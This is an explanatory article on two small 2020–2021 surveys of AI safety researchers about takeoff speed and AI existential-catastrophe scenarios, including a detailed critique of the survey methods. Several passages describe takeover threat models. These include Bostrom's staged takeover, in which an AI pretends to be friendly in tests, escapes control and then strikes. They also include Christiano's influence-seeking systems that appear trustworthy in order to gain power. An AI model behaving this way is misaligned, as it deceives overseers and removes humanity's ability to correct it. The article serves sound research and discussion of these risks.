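# Surveys of AI safety researchers on takeoff and catastrophe scenarios, 2020–2021

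## What is AI takeoff, and why were safety researchers surveyed in 2020 and 2021?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The term comes from a small field of researchers who study the long-term risks of AI and have argued since the 2000s about how takeoff would unfold. Some expect a single system to leap ahead of all others, perhaps within days. Others expect a series of increasingly capable systems to transform the world well before any of them far exceeds human ability.

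In two small surveys, AI safety researchers judged which kinds of AI catastrophe were most likely (August 2020) and how large the risk was (May 2021). Most respondents to the first survey also said they had come to see the classic scenario of a sudden leap as less likely. This may suggest that belief in a gradual takeoff had spread, but whether the surveys support that conclusion depends on who responded and exactly what they were asked.

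Both surveys concern existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second category includes outcomes in which many people survive but permanently lose any real say over their future. A disaster that killed millions would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered.

### Two meanings of speed

The speed of takeoff can mean either how much calendar time it takes or whether it includes a sudden jump, in which one project advances far beyond what anyone would have expected from past progress.

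Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the subject, classified takeoffs by how long they last. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* lists his categories: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later used "slow takeoff" for a process in which weaker systems change the world first. A two-year transition with no jump could therefore be moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. Researchers complained about this at the time. One objected in a forum discussion that "slow takeoff" had no agreed meaning, so a speaker could not know whether listeners would hear a claim about the absence of jumps or one about centuries.

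A later forecast shows how much the two meanings can differ. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate all of them. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the report, he expected this to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. Measured from human-level to significantly superhuman AI, this takeoff would last less than a year, even though progress would be continuous throughout.

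A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, often with a sudden jump. A gradual takeoff, also called a slow, soft or continuous takeoff, has no sudden jump. Weaker but already transformative systems come first, though the takeoff can still happen quickly.

### One leap or many steps

The fast picture owes most to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace it back to I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine clever enough to design better machines sets off a runaway series of improvements. Bostrom expressed the dynamics in a short equation:

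rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. At first people supply the effort. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. Growth is exponential if recalcitrance stays constant and effort rises in proportion to intelligence, and faster still if recalcitrance falls. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. Most readers remember the version in which one system rapidly surpasses everyone else and then does whatever its goals require.

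In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued for a gradual takeoff. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would have nearly the same effect on economic growth and military power. His test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff involves an economy growing some six times faster than the 3% a year he treats as ordinary. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a shorter post from the same month, Christiano wrote that the disagreement is about what the world will look like before powerful AI exists. In a gradual takeoff, everything would be "already going crazy" by then, whereas in a fast one the world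 would look much like it did in 2018, except that somebody would be about to gain a decisive advantage. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Both positions are compatible with AI improving itself. Exponential growth is continuous, so a gradualist can accept that self-improvement creates a feedback loop. They would add that a slightly weaker AI will already have been improving itself slightly less effectively. The two sides still disagree about whether that weaker AI would matter much.

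Christiano considered the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, yet groups of humans outcompete them overwhelmingly, and an almost-finished AI that resembled a chimpanzee would be of little use. His answer was that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas developers will optimise each weak AI for usefulness. In a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky rejected this answer, arguing that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. He argued that an AI that could conceal 95% of what it was doing would wait to strike until it could conceal everything. He expected world output to stay on its trend until the world abruptly ended. The debate took place in September 2021, after both surveys, so no respondent could have had it in mind.

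History gives the gradualists some support. Burden and colleagues cite an investigation by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, which suggests that discontinuous progress has been rare across technologies. Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. People who expect a fast takeoff therefore need to explain why AI should be different, as Yudkowsky tries to do with his argument about chimpanzees, but the rarity of past discontinuities doesn't prove them wrong.

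A gradual takeoff is not safe either. Burden and colleagues judge that dropping the assumption of a sudden jump barely weakens the case for existential risk, because several writers have described plausible ways in which AI could improve steadily and still end up outside human control. A researcher could therefore stop expecting a fast takeoff and remain just as worried.

### Why the speed matters for research

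A fast takeoff may give no useful warning. If a system goes from unremarkable to overwhelming in a few days, its makers have to get its goals right the first time, because they cannot learn from a failure. In a gradual takeoff, weaker systems will probably misbehave first, while people can still shut them down and work out what went wrong.

*Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, a post written after the surveys, describes how takeoff speed also affects who does the safety research. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does already, so people who worry about it now will do most of the research on it. In a gradual takeoff, companies will meet many of the same problems in their own products and have their own reasons to fix them. Researchers who worry about catastrophe should then look for the problems that industry will neglect, so their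 choice of project depends partly on a guess about what will be obvious to whom.

Early warnings may help less than expected, however. Burden and colleagues point out that the ability to deceive could improve suddenly even while AI in general improves smoothly. The weaker systems would then look better behaved than their successors. Companies might also carry on despite the warnings, since each new system earns money and adds only a little to the danger.

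Takeoff scenarios also differ in how many powerful systems emerge. If one system outgrows the rest of the world, the outcome depends almost entirely on its goals and on the few people who build it. If many systems of comparable strength spread through the economy, rivalry between companies and between states also becomes a problem, and regulators and diplomats have more to do. The number of systems is only loosely tied to the speed of takeoff, because a single country or company could pull far ahead by steady steps, much as the industrial powers of western Europe once did.

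### The two surveys

A risk scenario describes how AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. By 2020 there were many more of these scenarios than before, and a researcher's choice of problem depended on which ones seemed credible. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021) gives this as the reason for running the first survey. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had supplied the original scenarios. Critics had since attacked these and proposed others, almost all within the previous four years or so. Most of the new scenarios appeared only in blog posts, which were sketchier than a book and less rigorous than a journal article. As a result, it was no longer clear which scenarios experts found plausible. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wanted to help researchers decide which ones to analyse first. They also thought that leading researchers influence everyone else in the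 field, so the full range of their views should be public.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran the second survey after an argument on an online forum. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021), he recounts criticising an analysis that gave a low probability to one class of AI risk scenarios. He had quoted his own 2017 prediction about how worried safety researchers were, and the conversation prompted him to ask them.

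The dates are as follows:

- **August 2020:** the scenario survey. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent it to 135 people, and 75 replied.
- **3–26 May 2021:** the risk survey. Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people, and 44 replied.
- **8 June 2021:** Carlier, Clarke and Schuett published a shortened version of their results.

The answers to the scenario survey were about ten months old when it was published in 2021. Respondents gave them a few months after OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that could switch between adding numbers, summarising texts, answering questions and writing essays with only a change in its instructions. Burden and colleagues count models of this type as the first to approach truly general-purpose systems. The survey therefore captured at most the beginning of any effect GPT-3 had on opinion about takeoff.

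Both surveys went to technical safety researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, and to governance researchers, who study policy, strategy and institutions for AI. Bensinger approached people at six organisations:

- **MIRI**, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name and which works on the safety of advanced AI.
- **FHI**, the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's future.
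- **CHAI**, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.
- **Open Philanthropy**, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk and also publishes research of its own.
- **OpenAI**, the company that built GPT-3.
- **DeepMind**, Google's AI laboratory in London, whose program AlphaGo beat the best human players of Go.

Carlier and colleagues' own list of a dozen organisations includes MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, but neither of the two companies.

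### How to read the figures

The results of both surveys are mainly average probabilities, which depend on whether the average is a mean or a median. The mean is the sum of all answers divided by their number, and the median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. If five people put the chance of an event at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 64%, the mean is 20% and the median is 10%, because the one very high answer raises the mean without changing the median. The means in both surveys are also higher than the medians.

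Respondents to the scenario survey had to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and estimate the probability that each scenario was the cause. These estimates are conditional probabilities, meaning they assume that something else has happened, so they don't show how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. For example, someone who puts the overall risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both give a scenario a conditional probability of 40%. The first person then believes the scenario has a 0.4% chance of happening, and the second believes it has a 20% chance.

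The probability that a catastrophe came from a fast takeoff is a poor guide to how likely a fast takeoff is. A researcher might think that takeoff has only a 20% chance of being fast, but that a fast takeoff would end in catastrophe half the time and a gradual one only 5% of the time. The chance of a fast takeoff that ends in catastrophe is then 10%, and the chance of a gradual one that does is 4%. Fast takeoff accounts for 10 of those 14 percentage points, so this researcher, who strongly expects a gradual takeoff, would have to say that a catastrophe, if one happened, had about a 71% chance of having come from a fast one.

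## Which catastrophe scenarios did researchers find most likely?

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked researchers about five scenarios, and none was rated clearly more likely than the others overall. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, researchers gave each scenario a median probability of between 10% and 12.5%. Individual estimates varied much more than these medians, and many researchers had little confidence in their answers.

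Of the 135 researchers sent the online questionnaire, 75 (56%) replied. Beforehand, about ten people each filled in a draft during a call and said aloud whatever confused them. Clarke describes these trials in *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (2021).

Respondents gave a conditional probability for each of the five scenarios and for "other" scenarios. A catastrophe counted as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This included wars and crimes in which people use AI, and AI systems acting against everyone's wishes. Respondents chose probabilities from a list, because people reason poorly about very small probabilities when they have to come up with the numbers themselves. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett told them not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

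The five scenarios were those that had featured most in earlier discussions. Respondents also answered separate questions about the overall risk.

### Three kinds of AI takeover

Three of the scenarios end in an AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals people would not want make the most important decisions about the future.

The scenario that the questionnaire calls "Superintelligence" is Bostrom's fast takeoff with a single AI system whose goals are hostile to humanity. The future then contains very little of what people value. *Superintelligence 8*, another of the reading-group guides to the book, divides the takeover into four stages:

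1. Researchers build a "seed" AI, which becomes increasingly good at helping to improve itself.
2. The AI passes Bostrom's crossover, and an intelligence explosion follows. It may then acquire abilities it still lacks, such as hacking, strategy, manipulating people or inventing weapons.
3. It makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes human control if it needs to.
4. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing humans at the outset so that they cannot resist.

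The third stage explains why the AI's makers might not stop it. In an excerpt from the book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines years in which smarter AI has always been safer AI. Driverless cars have fewer accidents as they improve, and military robots kill fewer bystanders. When a much more general system behaves well in tests, its makers assume the pattern is continuing and release it. But a system with hostile goals also has reason to behave well while it is weak, so its makers cannot tell from good behaviour in tests which kind of system they have built. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system becomes strong enough to strike and does so.

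An AI can be "hostile" without being malicious. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by giving helpful answers and making money. Later it realises that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If people can still stop it, it may hide the idea until they can't.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the reading-group guide quotes, doubted that a large increase in intelligence would bring a matching increase in power. Bostrom had argued that a small increase in brain size and complexity made humans enormously more powerful than other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. A superintelligent computer might therefore compare with a human as an elephant compares with a mouse, rather than as a human compares with a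 mouse. If Davis is right, the first two stages could happen without the AI ever being able to complete the fourth.

The next two scenarios come from Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). In both, companies and governments already use AI widely when humans lose control. He thought real failures would probably not resemble a powerful AI taking its creators by surprise.

Part 1 of Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" is about goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning can try vast numbers of strategies, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they actually want.

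Companies and governments would then rely on measurable substitutes, such as profits instead of value to customers, or reported crimes instead of safety. These would work well enough at first, but eventually the best way to raise profits would be to manipulate customers and regulators, and the best way to reduce complaints about crime would be to suppress them. Humans would notice and correct the measures until the corrections became too complicated for people to work out. AI systems would then have to make the corrections too, again by pursuing something measurable. A country that tried to slow this process would fall behind economically and militarily.

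In Part 1, people might never all agree that things had gone wrong, especially since they really would be getting richer for a while. The scenario also doesn't require anyone to die. It counts as an existential catastrophe because humans permanently lose influence over the future, although under the questionnaire's definition they needed to lose only "some" of it.

Part 2 is more violent. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own purposes would also score well, because doing its job well would help it get more responsibility. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and far fewer would match what its makers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any is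 sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending. He still found it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear unless people tried to prevent it.

AI systems that seek influence would be difficult to weed out, because if people give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain influence. There might be isolated failures, such as an automated company that takes its investors' money and disappears, but most of these systems would go on being useful. The danger comes when society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. The systems then have less reason to cooperate, because they are seeking influence after the collapse. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might cause the first few failures, and the disruption would cause more. Humans would be left with powerful systems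 that they could not get rid of.

Christiano also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and nobody carries it out, because the automated institutions beneath them no longer respond.

Part 2 also includes a treacherous turn, but it involves many systems and does not need a sudden jump in ability. It differs from the classic story partly in degree. Christiano wrote that if takeoff were fast enough, he would expect something more like the classic story, with the same basic problems arising inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

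### War and misuse

In the remaining two scenarios, people cause the catastrophe and AI gives them the means or the motive. For the war scenario, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett referred respondents to Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from FHI. Dafoe suggested that advanced AI could give a great power a reason to start a war. It might give an extreme advantage to whoever strikes first, create new weapons, or shift the balance of power. A country that expects to be much weaker in a few years may prefer to fight now. A war could also start by accident if AI made a crisis harder to understand and let it escalate faster than humans could manage.

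Under the questionnaire's definition, the catastrophe had to result directly from deliberate human actions, such as the use of nuclear or AI-enabled weapons, and would not have happened without developments in AI. The requirement of deliberate action fits a preventive war better than an accidental one. Dafoe also expected countries in a close race to spend less time on safety, which would make a takeover more likely. Someone worried mainly about international competition could therefore have expressed that worry through more than one of the overlapping scenarios.

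The questionnaire's misuse scenario came from Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which explained why Open Philanthropy was making AI a priority. In this scenario, AI speeds up the development of some enormously powerful technology, which then reaches an authoritarian government, a terrorist group or somebody else who wants power. Karnofsky thought the damage could be almost limitless and perhaps permanent. The questionnaire excluded misuse in a war that AI had brought about, to avoid counting the same event twice.

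Karnofsky did not say what the technology would be, but others have given examples. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the blogger Scott Alexander mentions terrorists with new biological weapons, billionaires who use AI to become a permanent ruling class, and a dictatorship that uses AI to predict and crush dissent. Dafoe described how lie detectors, sensors everywhere and autonomous weapons might move power from the public to the leaders of such a regime, and said existing democracies could become totalitarian too. Like part 1 of Christiano's account, this could be an existential catastrophe that most people survive.

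### The averages

The five scenarios had medians of 10% to 12.5% and means of 15% to 18%. "Other" had a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. Alexander was surprised that the scenarios were rated so similarly. He had expected war and misuse to score higher than "Superintelligence", because people could destroy civilisation with AI's help before anyone built the kind of system the more speculative scenario requires.

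"Other" was the most popular single option, but it covers every scenario that the questionnaire left out, so none of them has to be more likely than the named five. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, and according to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, most of these had no public write-up. At least a few were variations on the three takeover scenarios.

A reader's comment on *What failure looks like* describes three other scenarios that might belong there. AI-powered propaganda could leave everyone effectively insane. Groups of humans might settle different parts of the universe and build supposed utopias that are terrible. AI systems might also commit themselves permanently to a mistaken version of human values, because fixed goals make it easier for them to merge and cooperate.

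The median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios a combined probability of 50%. The total for all kinds of takeover was probably a little higher, because some answers under "other" also described takeovers.

These medians do not have to add up, because the middle answer for one scenario may come from a different person than the middle answer for another. They are therefore consistent even though three medians of at most 12.5% add up to no more than 37.5%, not 50%, and all six add up to between 70% and 82.5%, not 100%.

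If six respondents each gave 50% to a different one of the six options and 10% to each of the other five, every option would have a median of 10% and a mean of about 17%. The six medians would add up to only 60%, even though each respondent's answers add up to 100%.

These invented figures are close to the real ones, so six people who disagree completely about which scenario is most likely can produce almost the same averages as the survey did. Six people who think all the scenarios are about equally likely could also do so, although their medians would be nearer 17%. The averages alone therefore show very little about how far respondents agreed.

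### How much respondents disagreed

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett used several other measures to show that respondents disagreed considerably. One was how many scenarios each person considered unlikely:

| Probability given | At least one scenario | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 96% of respondents | 89% | 64% |
| 5% or less | 77% | 51% | not published |

The 96% figure is limited evidence of strong opinions. An even split would give each of the six options about 17%, so a respondent with only mild preferences could easily give one of them 10%. The 51% who gave two or more scenarios at most 5% are better evidence.

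The researchers' strong opinions reflect disagreement, at least about the five named scenarios. Every median was at least 10%, so at least half of the people who rated each scenario gave it 10% or more. Different people must therefore have given low estimates to different scenarios.

For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or higher. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of respondents gave 5% or less and a quarter gave 20% or more, an interquartile range of 15 percentage points. No other option had a narrower range, and the widest was 31 points. "Superintelligence" had also received far more public discussion than the other options, which may have brought people's views closer together, but one comparison isn't enough to show that.

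Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also calculated the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between individual answers and their mean. It was 13 percentage points for "Superintelligence" and ranged from 9 to 18 points across the six options. For comparison, they considered an extreme case in which respondents split into six equal groups, each completely certain of a different option.

In that case, one sixth of respondents give any particular option 100% and the other five sixths give it 0%, so the mean is 16.7%. The believers are 83.3 points away from the mean, and everyone else is 16.7 points away. The average distance is

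(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) ≈ 27.8 percentage points,

or about 28. If everyone gave the same answer, it would be zero. The observed 9 to 18 points are therefore roughly one third to two thirds of the way from complete agreement to complete polarisation.

Few researchers would be 100% certain of one scenario, so the benchmark makes the real disagreement look smaller than it was. A more realistic comparison is with the six imaginary respondents who each gave 50% to a favourite scenario and 10% to each of the others. Their mean absolute deviation is about 11 points, slightly less than the 13 observed for "Superintelligence".

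When a reader asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another, Clarke replied that there were only weak correlations between some of them, and that stronger ones might have appeared if everyone had rated every scenario. Weak correlations do not rule out separate camps. Even in the fully polarised case, most people give 0% to both options in any pair, so the correlation between the two is only −0.2.

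Carlier, Clarke and Schuett collected their data before deciding how to analyse it. In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, Clarke says this is a reason to be somewhat more sceptical of their conclusions. For example, they may have chosen the 10% and 5% thresholds after seeing the answers. But the finding of disagreement does not depend on those thresholds, because the quartiles and mean absolute deviations also support it.

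### Means that do not add up

Unlike medians, means should add up to 100% if every respondent rates all six options and each person's answers total 100%. The published means add up to at least 105%, and rounding can account for only about three points of the excess. A later post about takeover scenarios, which used a draft of the full results, gave means of 16% for "Superintelligence", 18% for part 1 and 16% for part 2. War and misuse had means of at least 15% each according to the original summary, and "other" had 25%.

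The later post also gave war and misuse a combined mean of 26%. The earlier publication's means of at least 15% each would add up to at least 30%, or 29% if both were rounded up, so at least one publication is wrong if both describe the same set of answers.

One possible explanation is that people skipped scenarios. Suppose four researchers would rate war at 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%, giving a mean of 15%. If one of the two who would say 10% has thought about war for less than an hour and leaves the question blank, the mean rises to nearly 17%, and the other scenarios' means need not fall. The instruction to skip unfamiliar scenarios makes this plausible. The median of 12.5% is also weak evidence that people skipped scenarios. With 75 answers, the median has to be one of the answers given, and 12.5% would be an unusual option in a list of choices. With an even number of answers, it could be the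 midpoint between 10% and 15%.

The 26% may have been calculated by subtraction rather than by averaging respondents' answers. The same post gave the takeover scenarios a combined mean of 49%, and subtracting that and the 25% for "other" from 100% leaves exactly 26%. Neither publication confirms this, and overlap between the scenarios could also have led some respondents to give answers totalling more than 100%. Outsiders cannot check, because Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had promised respondents that nobody else would see the raw data.

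The error is small compared with the disagreement among respondents. If war and misuse really averaged 13% each, they would be a few points below the takeover scenarios instead of level with them, and still no scenario would stand out as the most likely.

### Confidence, professional background and priorities

Respondents also rated how certain they were of their answers, from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as they would be of the odds on a fair die). The median was 2, so some of the apparent disagreement may be guesswork. A researcher who gave misuse 30% might have said 15% a week later. Because everyone answered only once, there is no way to separate guesses that would change from settled differences of opinion.

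Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the results for his Alignment Newsletter, emphasised that the scenarios came out roughly equal overall even though individual researchers had strong opinions and did not spread their probability evenly. He saw this much disagreement about how a catastrophe would happen as another reason not to take Bensinger's estimates of the overall risk too seriously. The researchers may still have been highly uncertain, since people can favour one scenario while knowing that their reasons for it are weak.

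Professional background explains only a little of the disagreement. Alexander, who had seen the unpublished paper, reported that people working on policy were slightly more concerned about war and misuse, while technical researchers were slightly more concerned about failures to give AI systems the right goals. He found the graphs hard to read but put the difference at roughly 10% versus 15%. That gap of about five points is much smaller than the 15 points between the lower and upper quartiles for "Superintelligence", so researchers in the same field must often have disagreed by more than the average difference between the two fields.

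Carlier, Clarke and Schuett saw the results as a reason to study the neglected scenarios in more detail, since "Superintelligence" had received most of the attention but respondents did not rate it as more likely than the others. They acknowledged that earlier attempts had not resolved the disagreement, which might mean that progress is difficult, but thought that few people had really tried.

One reader used the figures to compare fields of research and calculated that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. A commenter replied that the estimates were too uncertain for this and that research fields do not match scenarios one to one. For instance, better cooperation between countries would probably reduce the risk of both a war and a takeover.

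## Did respondents understand the scenarios in the same way?

Respondents probably didn't all understand the scenarios in the same way, so some of their disagreement may have come from the questionnaire rather than from different beliefs about the future. Clarke set out much of the evidence in October 2021, in advice for anyone planning a similar survey. Nobody on the team had experience with surveys, and Clarke thought the resulting mistakes and trouble had plausibly outweighed the value of what the team learned.

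### Events that fit more than one scenario

In their descriptions, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett told respondents not to count a future under part 1 if "Superintelligence" or part 2 also happened in it, or under misuse if the misuse took place in a war that AI had brought about. These exclusions cover three of the ten possible pairs among the five scenarios. The descriptions gave no instructions for a future that combined a war with part 2, or misuse with "Superintelligence".

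Even the war and misuse scenarios can overlap. Suppose two countries fight a border war that would have happened without AI, and one of them uses an AI-designed weapon that kills everyone. This fits the war scenario, because AI made the war worse and the existential catastrophe would not have happened without it. It is also intentional misuse, and the exclusion does not apply, because the war would have happened anyway.

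The people who tested the draft noticed that the scenarios overlapped but disagreed about whether to make them mutually exclusive. More than once, the team changed this at one tester's request, and the next tester asked them to change it back. Clarke concluded that testers are good at finding flaws but bad at proposing improvements. More testing was difficult because the most useful testers came from the same small group of researchers that the team wanted to survey. Several respondents later pointed out the overlap, and Clarke agreed with them.

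Differences in how respondents understood the scenarios can matter a lot for a case such as a war during which AI systems take control. In one such case, two great powers go to war over AI, and each gives automated systems control of more and more of its forces. Some of these systems have learned to seek influence. The fighting destroys the institutions that kept them in check, the systems stop obeying orders, and humans never regain control.

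This case fits part 2, since several influence-seeking systems end up in charge and Christiano had named war as a possible trigger. It arguably also fits the war scenario, which requires deliberate human actions to be the proximate cause, but readers will disagree about whether the decision to fight or the machines' disobedience caused the catastrophe.

Now imagine four researchers with identical beliefs. Assuming an AI catastrophe, each gives this mixed event 40%, part 2 without a war 20%, a war without a takeover 20%, and everything else 20%. They could fill in the form in four ways:

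| Where the researcher puts the mixed event | Part 2 | War | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 2 only | 60% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| War only | 20% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Half in each | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| In full under both | 60% | 60% | 20% | 140% |

If half of a group put the event under part 2 and the other half put it under war, the mean for part 2 would be 40% and the mean absolute deviation would be 20 percentage points. That deviation is larger than the real survey found for any option, even though everyone in the group agrees about what is likely to happen.

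If the mixed event had a probability of 10% instead of 40%, the same split would produce a deviation of only 5 points. In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader, Maxime Riche, doubted that the three takeover scenarios overlapped much with war and misuse, while Clarke gave overlap as one reason not to base priorities on the figures. Neither could measure the overlap, because the questionnaire did not ask how likely the combinations were.

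There is some direct evidence that people classified similar futures differently. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024) used transcripts of all the descriptions respondents gave of "other" scenarios. Some described AI that leaves the world permanently stuck in a very bad state, yet Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives a dictatorship that entrenches itself forever as an example of misuse. Other respondents described systems that pursue the goals people set for them and seem aligned, but cause unexpected harm. Another researcher might well have counted that as part 1.

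Martin eventually sorted the scenarios by outcome, putting a terrorist's superweapon under "decay", along with other ways AI makes civilisation fragile, and permanent dictatorship under "totalitarianism". The survey's misuse scenario covered both, so two researchers could each have given it 20% even if one feared too little order and the other feared a permanent dictatorship.

### What counts as a catastrophe due to AI

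The survey's definition covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett listed three kinds of case that it included:

- AI directly causes the catastrophe.
- AI is a significant risk factor, and there would have been no catastrophe without its involvement.
- Humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

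A reader noticed that the definition was broader than the first two cases suggest. Suppose nobody has built human-level AI by 2050, and a nuclear war that year causes an existential catastrophe. If a well-designed AI would have prevented the war, humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by developing AI differently. Under the definition, the catastrophe therefore counts as due to AI, even though AI had no part in it.

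The team replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear in the instructions. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* records that Schuett called the criticism justified. His best guess was that most participants had not thought of these cases and that the cases had probably not distorted the results much, though he admitted it was hard to tell.

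Another reader objected to combining the dangers of too much AI and too little, because someone who learns that experts fear a catastrophe "due to AI" cannot tell whether to shut down AI research or fund more of it. The reply was that in both cases different decisions about AI would have saved humanity, and that the survey was about what might go wrong, not what to do. The definition did not count the absence of a helpful kind of AI if the laws of physics made it impossible, because no human decision could change that.

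This reply works better for a question about the total risk than for the scenario questions. A nuclear war that happened for lack of AI doesn't fit the war scenario, which requires developments in AI to have made the catastrophe possible. Respondents would have had to put it under "other", along with everything else not on the list. The answer would then be uninformative even as an account of what went wrong.

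The two readings can also change every other number on the form. Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance that AI helps to cause an existential catastrophe, including 2 percentage points from war, and a further 5% chance of a catastrophe that better AI would have prevented. If the researcher leaves out the preventable catastrophes, war has a conditional probability of 2/10, or 20%. If they are included, war falls to 2/15, or about 13%, and they add 33 percentage points to "other".

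Schuett's guess that few people read the question this way has some support. Martin's summary of the "other" answers mentions fragile infrastructure and the erosion of values, but no catastrophe caused by a lack of AI. This is weak evidence, since only some respondents described what they had in mind.

### Failures that nobody notices

Clarke's more general complaint was that the questions asked for precise numbers about imprecise ideas. "A loss of at least 10% of the future's value" is more precise than "existential catastrophe", and "X would not have happened without Y" is more precise than "X happened because of Y". Respondents who understand a vague phrase differently are answering different questions, but each still chooses a percentage. The people running the survey then average the percentages and may never discover the problem, a kind of failure Clarke called "silent".

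The scenario descriptions left plenty of room for different interpretations, since each was only one or a few sentences long and relied on a book, a post or a report for the rest. Respondents may have differed about which details were essential. The label "Superintelligence" added to the ambiguity, because Bostrom's book of that name describes many scenarios. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett later thought they had probably been wrong to use it for only one of them.

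Alexander's summary shows how easily the details of the scenarios can shift. The survey's "Superintelligence" scenario involves a single AI system, but he writes of "one (or a few)". Part 2 involves multiple systems, but he allows for one very important AI, such as one that controls nuclear weapons. Some looseness is natural in an informal piece for a general audience, but a respondent who remembered the scenarios as he describes them would have classified some takeovers differently from one who followed the survey's wording. He also describes the estimate of overall risk as the chance that unaligned AI will cause human extinction, but the question included war, misuse and outcomes in which humanity survives.

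More careful wording might not have solved the problem. Clarke thought that many of these ideas could not yet be divided up in a way that the vast majority of participants would have accepted. For instance, a threshold of 10% of the future's value is precise, but a researcher might reasonably deny that a loss becomes an existential catastrophe at that point.

In one part of the questionnaire, the team tried to learn which arguments motivated people to work on AI risk, and divided these into "general" and "specific". A general argument might be that AI will transform the world and so deserves attention, whereas a specific one describes how a catastrophe would happen. Some respondents rejected the distinction and others misunderstood it, so the team drew no clear conclusions from the answers. Clarke also suspected that people's motives are too personal to fit into categories. The problem did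 less harm than an unnoticed one would have, because the team knew not to rely on the results.

### Skipped scenarios

Respondents were told to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour, to keep uninformed guesses out of the results. As a result, different groups rated different scenarios. Someone who has spent hours on a scenario probably takes it more seriously than someone who dismissed it after ten minutes, so the rule may have raised the estimates for all five scenarios. The effect was probably weakest for "Superintelligence", which nearly everyone in the field would have thought about. Because of this problem, Clarke later advised against setting the bar for expertise too high.

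The rule also makes it unclear how respondents should assign probabilities that are supposed to add up to 100%. A researcher who skips misuse could divide the full 100% among the remaining options or leave part of it unassigned, so two researchers with the same beliefs could give different numbers. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett did not publish the number of people who rated each scenario, which would have shown how much this mattered.

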